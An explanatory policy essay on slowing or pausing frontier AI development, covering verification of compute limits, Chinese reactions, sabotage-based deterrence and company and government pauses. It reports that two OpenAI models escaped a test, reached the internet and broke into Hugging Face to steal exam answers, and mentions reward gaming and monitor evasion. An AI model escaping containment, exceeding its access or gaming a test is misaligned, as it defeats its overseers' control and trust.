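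The memorandum now under discussion could extend such rules to drones by setting a minimum distance from crewed ships and requiring a drone that loses its radio link to turn away from them. Either navy could use its own radar to check compliance, without seeing the other's software. Under these rules, the Chinese drone in the imaginary crisis would have turned away, and the American captain would have had no reason to fire.

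## Proposals to control the pace of AI development

Proposals to control the pace of AI development would limit how fast the most capable models improve, whoever uses them. A rule that keeps drones away from warships, by contrast, limits what a navy does with AI but leaves companies free to build better models.

General-purpose models make it hard to limit military AI without also limiting civilian AI. A model that gets better at programming usually also gets better at finding flaws in software, so a company can't easily improve one skill and hold back the other. Slowing the development of these models would therefore slow progress in both military hacking and medical research, but it wouldn't slow work on the many weapons that need little compute.

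Proposals to control the pace of AI development include a pause, in which developers stop training stronger models for a time, and a slowdown, in which they continue at a lower rate. Governments and companies could also now build the means to check and enforce a slowdown, and decide later whether to use them. Critics often treat a request for this option as a demand for a pause.

### AI that builds its successors

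The current debate began on 4 June 2026 with Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, in which Marina Favaro and Jack Clark warned that AI might become able to design and train its own successors without people. Researchers call this recursive self-improvement. By May, Claude was writing more than 80% of the code that Anthropic added to its products and tools, and the typical engineer was adding eight times as much code per day as in 2024. Favaro and Clark concede that counting lines of code overstates the gain, and that people were still much better at choosing which problems to work on.

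Sceptics think the evidence shows only faster programming. Gary Marcus, a longtime critic of the industry, called the paper a "bait and switch" because people supervised the work it described, according to Fudan University's *Why is Anthropic Calling for a Pause in Frontier Model R&D?* (2026). But a country that doubts research can be fully automated could still worry about a rival whose researchers work several times faster.

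Anthropic said it expected to slow down or pause if other leading developers verifiably did the same. It said this would require well-funded laboratories in several countries to stop on the same terms, each with a way to check the others. An agreement would also have to state what starts and ends a pause and who settles disputes. A single company could pause immediately, but Anthropic thought this would mainly change which company was ahead.

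Goldstein objects that the paper never mentions the word "China". He thinks a worldwide pause can't be achieved without China, and that China's interest in safeguards is largely an attempt to reduce the American lead. Anthropic's condition about several countries clearly implies China, as the Fudan researchers noted. But Goldstein is right that the paper gives no reason for China to agree.

Three months later, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), by Anthropic's chief executive, called for companies to slow the rate at which they improve their models. According to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*, the plan has three steps: outside evaluators would work inside each company, companies in democracies would agree on limits, and democratic governments would then try to coordinate with authoritarian ones. Amodei hoped to gain a year or two for safety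 research. He also wanted to keep advanced chips from China and stop distillation, so that China could not overtake the United States during the slowdown. The plan would protect the American lead, but it would ask China to slow down while it is behind and has fewer chips.

### "Pacing the Frontier"

On 28 July, between Anthropic's paper and Amodei's essay, employees of the leading AI companies published a short statement, "Pacing the Frontier". It asks the US government to "support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools" for deliberately pacing "the frontier of automated AI development", but does not yet call for a slowdown.

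The statement came a week after OpenAI revealed that two of its models had escaped from a test. The models found a previously unknown software flaw, reached the internet and broke into the AI company Hugging Face to steal the answers to a hacking exam, according to *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026).

The signatories included Amodei, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, Meta's AI chief scientist Shengjia Zhao and Anca Dragan, who leads safety work at Google DeepMind. *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, by the blogger thezvi, put the total at 1,224. According to a rough count it reproduced, about 9.8% of Anthropic's staff had signed, compared with 3.3% at OpenAI and 1.9% at Google and its AI laboratory. Hardly anyone from Elon Musk's xAI seems to have signed. Anthropic supplied a little under half of the names, so the statement is less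 of an industry consensus than the number of companies suggests, although senior staff at several rivals also signed.

The signatories also disagreed about what they had signed. Danny Sawyer of Google thinks deliberate pacing might do more harm than good, but would rather have a plan than panic in a crisis, according to The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research*. John Schulman of Thinking Machines would prefer that the companies design the tools voluntarily before the government steps in.

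Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, thinks the statement is too weak. In comments that thezvi reprinted, he complains that it describes a danger to civilization in the language of ordinary product safety. He doubts that "security measures" could contain machines that rapidly improve themselves. If he is right, governments would have to use the option to slow development before such machines exist, but the statement does not specify what should prompt them to do so.

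Other critics object to who would be in charge. Karpf (2026) asks in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* whether the AI industry should police itself, and points out that Amodei's company was winning the race he wanted to slow and preparing to sell shares. Sponsors of state AI laws nevertheless want the companies to begin at once. In a September letter published by the New York State Assembly (2026), they called for a mutually agreed pacing framework. Competition law is an obstacle, because rivals that agree to hold back a product may be acting as a cartel. Amodei accepts that some forms of coordination would need government support.

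### Chinese responses

China's foreign ministry responded to Amodei's essay within two days. Its spokesman, Guo Jiakun, said "fear-mongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would only disrupt the global governance of AI, according to Xinhua's *Fear-mongering will only disrupt process of global AI governance* (2026). A Global Times editorial said the essay's real purpose was to hold back Chinese AI and preserve an American monopoly, according to Mint's *AI development pace debate grows*.

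The Fudan University researchers had already questioned Anthropic's motives in June. The company published its paper three days after filing confidentially to sell shares, and released two powerful new models the following week. The researchers also found it hard to reconcile a call for a global pause with Anthropic's work for the National Security Agency. A Chinese official could reasonably ask whether a pause would cover that work.

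Opposition had not weakened by December. Gao Wen, who sits on China's national advisory committee on AI strategy, told a forum in Hong Kong that "development is paramount", according to *China's AI Experts Reject US Calls to Slow Frontier Research* (Faisal, 2026). Gao wanted rules that make AI trustworthy without holding back research.

Despite these responses, China has acknowledged that AI could be dangerous. Mint also reports that China's internet regulator has updated its safety framework to warn that AI could outgrow human control, and Beijing has agreed to a channel for reporting AI incidents to Washington. President Trump has not offered a joint slowdown for China to accept or reject, and he called the fears about AI a "hoax" on the day Guo spoke. China has publicly rejected the plans of American companies, but this is weaker evidence of what it would accept from an American government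 than its response to an official offer would be.

### Checking that a rival has slowed down

Two rivals can keep up restraint only if each notices cheating in time to respond. Inspectors checking a slowdown would probably work in four steps:

1. Count the chips. A few factories, most of them in Taiwan, make the best AI chips. Inspectors could register each chip there and later check that it is where its owner says.
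2. Monitor the data centres. Electricity meters and network equipment show how hard the chips are working and whether thousands of them are exchanging data, as they must to train a large model.
3. Inspect the training runs. Each chip would store an occasional fingerprint of the model it was working on. The developer would hand over a record of the training, and inspectors would repeat small parts of it to see whether the fingerprints matched.
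4. Search for secret sites. Satellites can spot large buildings and cooling equipment, and intelligence agencies can follow electricity use, purchases and tips from employees.

Yonadav Shavit worked out much of the third step in *What Does It Take to Catch a Chinchilla?* (2023). Its great advantage is that inspectors need to check only a sample of the chips. If a forbidden run uses $k$ of a country's $N$ registered chips, and inspectors check $m$ of them at random, the chance that they find at least one chip from the run is about

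$$1-\left(1-\frac{k}{N}\right)^m$$

Suppose an agreement forbids training runs of $10^{26}$ operations, and a good chip performs $4 \times 10^{14}$ useful operations a second. A developer would need about 32,000 chips to complete such a run in 90 days. If the country has a million registered chips, checking a random 100 of them gives a 96% chance of catching the run.

The sample would not include chips that nobody registered. The Supermicro smuggling case alone may have involved about 67,000 chips, enough for two runs of 32,000 at once. But each run would draw about 48 megawatts, assuming 1.5 kilowatts per chip with cooling, and a new site that uses that much electricity is hard to hide. A developer could more easily hide the chips in a large data centre that already had a legitimate purpose, and inspectors would have to go inside to find them.

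Very little of this system exists. No international body inspects AI training, and no government requires chips to store fingerprints. The nearest thing to an inspection is the work of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. In October 2026, Anthropic gave six METR staff members access similar to an employee's, according to the company's *An update on independent evaluators*.

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) shows the promise and limits of such access. METR could publish its main conclusions about risk and disclose that Anthropic had removed material. But Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to keep it from competitors. METR and Anthropic's own researchers were also unsure how to interpret much of that evidence. A Chinese inspector would probably not get to see evidence that a friendly American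 evaluator can't publish.

Military secrecy makes an agreement to slow AI development harder to verify. In May the Pentagon announced agreements with eight technology companies to run advanced AI on its classified networks, according to Fudan University. Neither the United States nor China is likely to let the other inspect its military's computers, and an agreement that exempted those computers would let each military use them to cheat.

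President Trump and the heads of several AI companies signed a voluntary domestic accord on 29 September. It asks each company to have an outside auditor assess its safety controls, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. The accord is not legally binding and does not limit the pace of AI development, but it could train the auditors needed for inspections under a later agreement.

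### The shrinking training run

The main difficulty for inspectors is that their target keeps getting smaller. Developers keep finding ways to reach the same result with less compute. Ho and colleagues estimated in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (December 2025) that this efficiency improves about sixfold a year. If that continues, a result that takes $10^{26}$ operations now will in two years take

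$$\frac{10^{26}}{6^2} \approx 2.8 \times 10^{24}$$

The table applies this to the imaginary inspection.

| | Now | In two years |
|---|---|---|
| Operations for the same result | $10^{26}$ | $2.8 \times 10^{24}$ |
| Chips for a 90-day run | 32,000 | 900 |
| Electricity | 48 megawatts | 1.3 megawatts |
| Chance that 100 random checks find it | 96% | 9% |

Inspectors might manage to check the roughly 3,300 chips needed to get back to a 95% chance. Finding a secret site would be much harder, because many ordinary factories also use 1.3 megawatts. A Chinese company could even do the work in about three and a half months on the roughly 750 rented chips that the November export rule permits without a licence.

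Governments would have to halve the compute limit every 4.6 months to keep forbidding the same model. The limit would soon apply to universities and small companies, and inspectors would have far more places to visit.

However, the calculation applies to matching a fixed result. If the frontier keeps advancing, a cheater with 900 chips would have only what the leaders had two years earlier. In a complete pause, the leaders stop advancing, so a cheater could catch up with a small cluster and then pass them with a somewhat larger one. A slowdown is therefore easier to protect from cheating than a long pause, and a short pause is easier to protect than either.

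On 4 December, Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) that better algorithms have driven most of the recent growth in what models can do. Anthropic used fewer than $10^{26}$ operations to train most of the Claude models it released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, so a limit set at that level would not have covered them.

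Kaplan calls compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research, because researchers need it to test their ideas. Limiting a laboratory's total compute should therefore slow the discovery of better algorithms as well as the training of large models, which makes it a better limit than a cap on each training run. Companies would also give up more, because they use the same chips to serve their customers.

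Another approach is to limit what a model can do, however much compute went into it. In OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki proposed that companies compare their models by pretraining loss. This measures how badly a model predicts the next piece of text at the end of pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, so lower is better. Companies would agree on a series of limits and not cross the next one until they could understand and monitor their models well enough.

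Kaplan welcomed the idea but showed how far the measure can mislead. Companies follow pretraining with reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and learns from its successes, and this can greatly improve a model without changing its pretraining loss. IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*, a report on a Chinese technology site, gives his figures for OpenAI's models, with a capability score that combines many tests:

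| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

A limit of 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 but allowed o3, the more capable model. It might also have pushed companies towards more reinforcement learning, which can teach a model to get high scores in ways its developers didn't want. Kaplan would combine several measures, including tests of finished models, checks on whether they can evade monitoring, and auditors inside the companies. This combination would be harder to cheat, but it would also give two governments more to disagree about.

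### Deterrence by sabotage

If inspection fails, states might still restrain each other with threats. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, made this case in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) with Eric Schmidt, a former head of Google, and Alexandr Wang of Scale AI. They argue that no great power would let a rival build AI that could dominate it, and that any state that tries to build such AI should expect sabotage. They call the result Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction.

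Sabotage could begin with spying and with cyberattacks that quietly spoil a training run. A state could then attack a data centre's power plants or cooling systems, and finally bomb the data centre itself. If the threat of these attacks is believable, no state should have to carry them out. Hendrycks and his co-authors want governments to make the steps clear in advance, build data centres away from cities, and use inspections to avoid needless attacks.

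States have sabotaged dangerous projects without starting a war. The Stuxnet computer worm, widely attributed to the United States and Israel, wrecked about 1,000 Iranian uranium centrifuges around 2010. This delayed Iran's nuclear programme, but Iran replaced the centrifuges and the programme grew.

Dangerous AI projects are harder to detect than centrifuges were. A nuclear attack is unmistakable, but a training run that will produce a decisive weapon may look like one that will produce a better chatbot. Suppose an intelligence agency watches 50 large projects and one is dangerous. If the agency recognizes the dangerous project 90% of the time and wrongly suspects 5% of the others, nearly three-quarters of its alarms will be false. More efficient training also helps the defender, because 900 chips fit in a bunker and training can restart elsewhere from a copy of a half-finished model.

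Sabotaging a rival's AI project also risks escalation. Cutting off a data centre's electricity may also black out a hospital or a naval base. During a crisis over Taiwan, American officials would not know at first whether China had attacked an AI project or begun a war, just as they can't tell what an intruder in a utility's network intends. A state may act too late if it waits until it is certain that a rival's project is dangerous, but acting earlier may start a war over a harmless product.

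The danger the proposal describes is real, but the arrangement may not be stable. A government that believed a rival was close to gaining a decisive advantage from AI might well attack, whether or not anyone had endorsed the doctrine. Both countries therefore have a reason to accept inspections, since a state that can show its projects are harmless is less likely to be attacked by a frightened rival.

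### What one company can stop

OpenAI paused some of its own work at least twice in 2026. The Hugging Face breach forced it to pause model training, according to Axios, and on 18 August it announced a two-week pause of some reinforcement learning. After a research model gained limited access to the internet, OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) describes this pause and a central system that can cut off a job's output within 35 seconds of an order to halt.

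These pauses show that a leading company can stop quickly and survive, but they are poor evidence that it would give up its lead. The autumn pause lasted 11 days, while even a small gap between American and Chinese models is about three months. OpenAI was also repairing its security, which it had good reason to do whatever its rivals did.

Anthropic went a little further on 30 November, when it said it had delayed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve security and alignment. It will also wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for research into more capable ones, and wants Congress to require every leading laboratory to wait 60 to 90 days. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a sceptical blog post, objects that nobody outside the company saw the original start date or can check whether it keeps to the new one.

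The blogger concedes that Anthropic had disclosed a similar delay in its share prospectus, where a false statement carries legal risk, so the delay is probably real. The 14-day rule is harder to check because safety research is exempt and Anthropic decides which research counts as safety. An experiment on how models learn could easily serve both safety and capabilities research. METR's staff might be able to judge such cases, but China has no reason to trust an American evaluator.

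### What one government can stop

The US government has shown that it can hold back a model within hours. On 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls to order Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees, from its two newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic responded by withdrawing both models from every customer, according to Fudan University. Access returned on 1 July. The government then made OpenAI delay the full release of GPT-5.6 and offer it in restricted tiers, according to Nolan.

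The US government issued an order controlling who could use Anthropic's models, and it did so without a new law. This weakens the claim that nobody can slow AI development. *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System*, an October article in Lawfare, describes the arrangement as licensing in practice. But the order did not stop Anthropic from training better models. The government also published few rules for its decisions, so a foreign government could not predict the next one or treat it as a commitment.

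Whether the United States could slow down alone depends on how much Chinese companies rely on American progress. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* puts China six to seven months behind the United States and estimates that the gap would be 13 to 14 months if Chinese companies could not follow American ones. Following lets them distil American models, copy methods that already work and buy training data after its price has fallen, so they would have less to copy if American companies produced fewer advances.

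Suppose China is six and a half months behind and American companies go at half speed for a year, making six months' progress. Chinese companies at full speed would make 12 months' progress and end the year two weeks behind. If having less to copy slowed them to three-quarters speed, they would make nine months' progress and still be three and a half months behind.

Withholding finished models from the public could reduce the US lead even less, because Chinese companies would be unable to use the models and so could not distil them. It would also leave more time to repair software. But it would not slow research inside the companies, where recursive self-improvement would begin. The National Security Agency could also still use a model that the public did not have, so Chinese officials might regard what Americans considered a safety measure as a secret military advantage.

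ChinaTalk's estimates rest on little direct evidence, since Chinese companies do not reveal how much they copy. The estimates still support trying a short American slowdown without waiting for a treaty, provided someone measures the gap between American and Chinese AI every few months. They do not support a long slowdown, because Chinese companies that had caught up would no longer depend on American progress.
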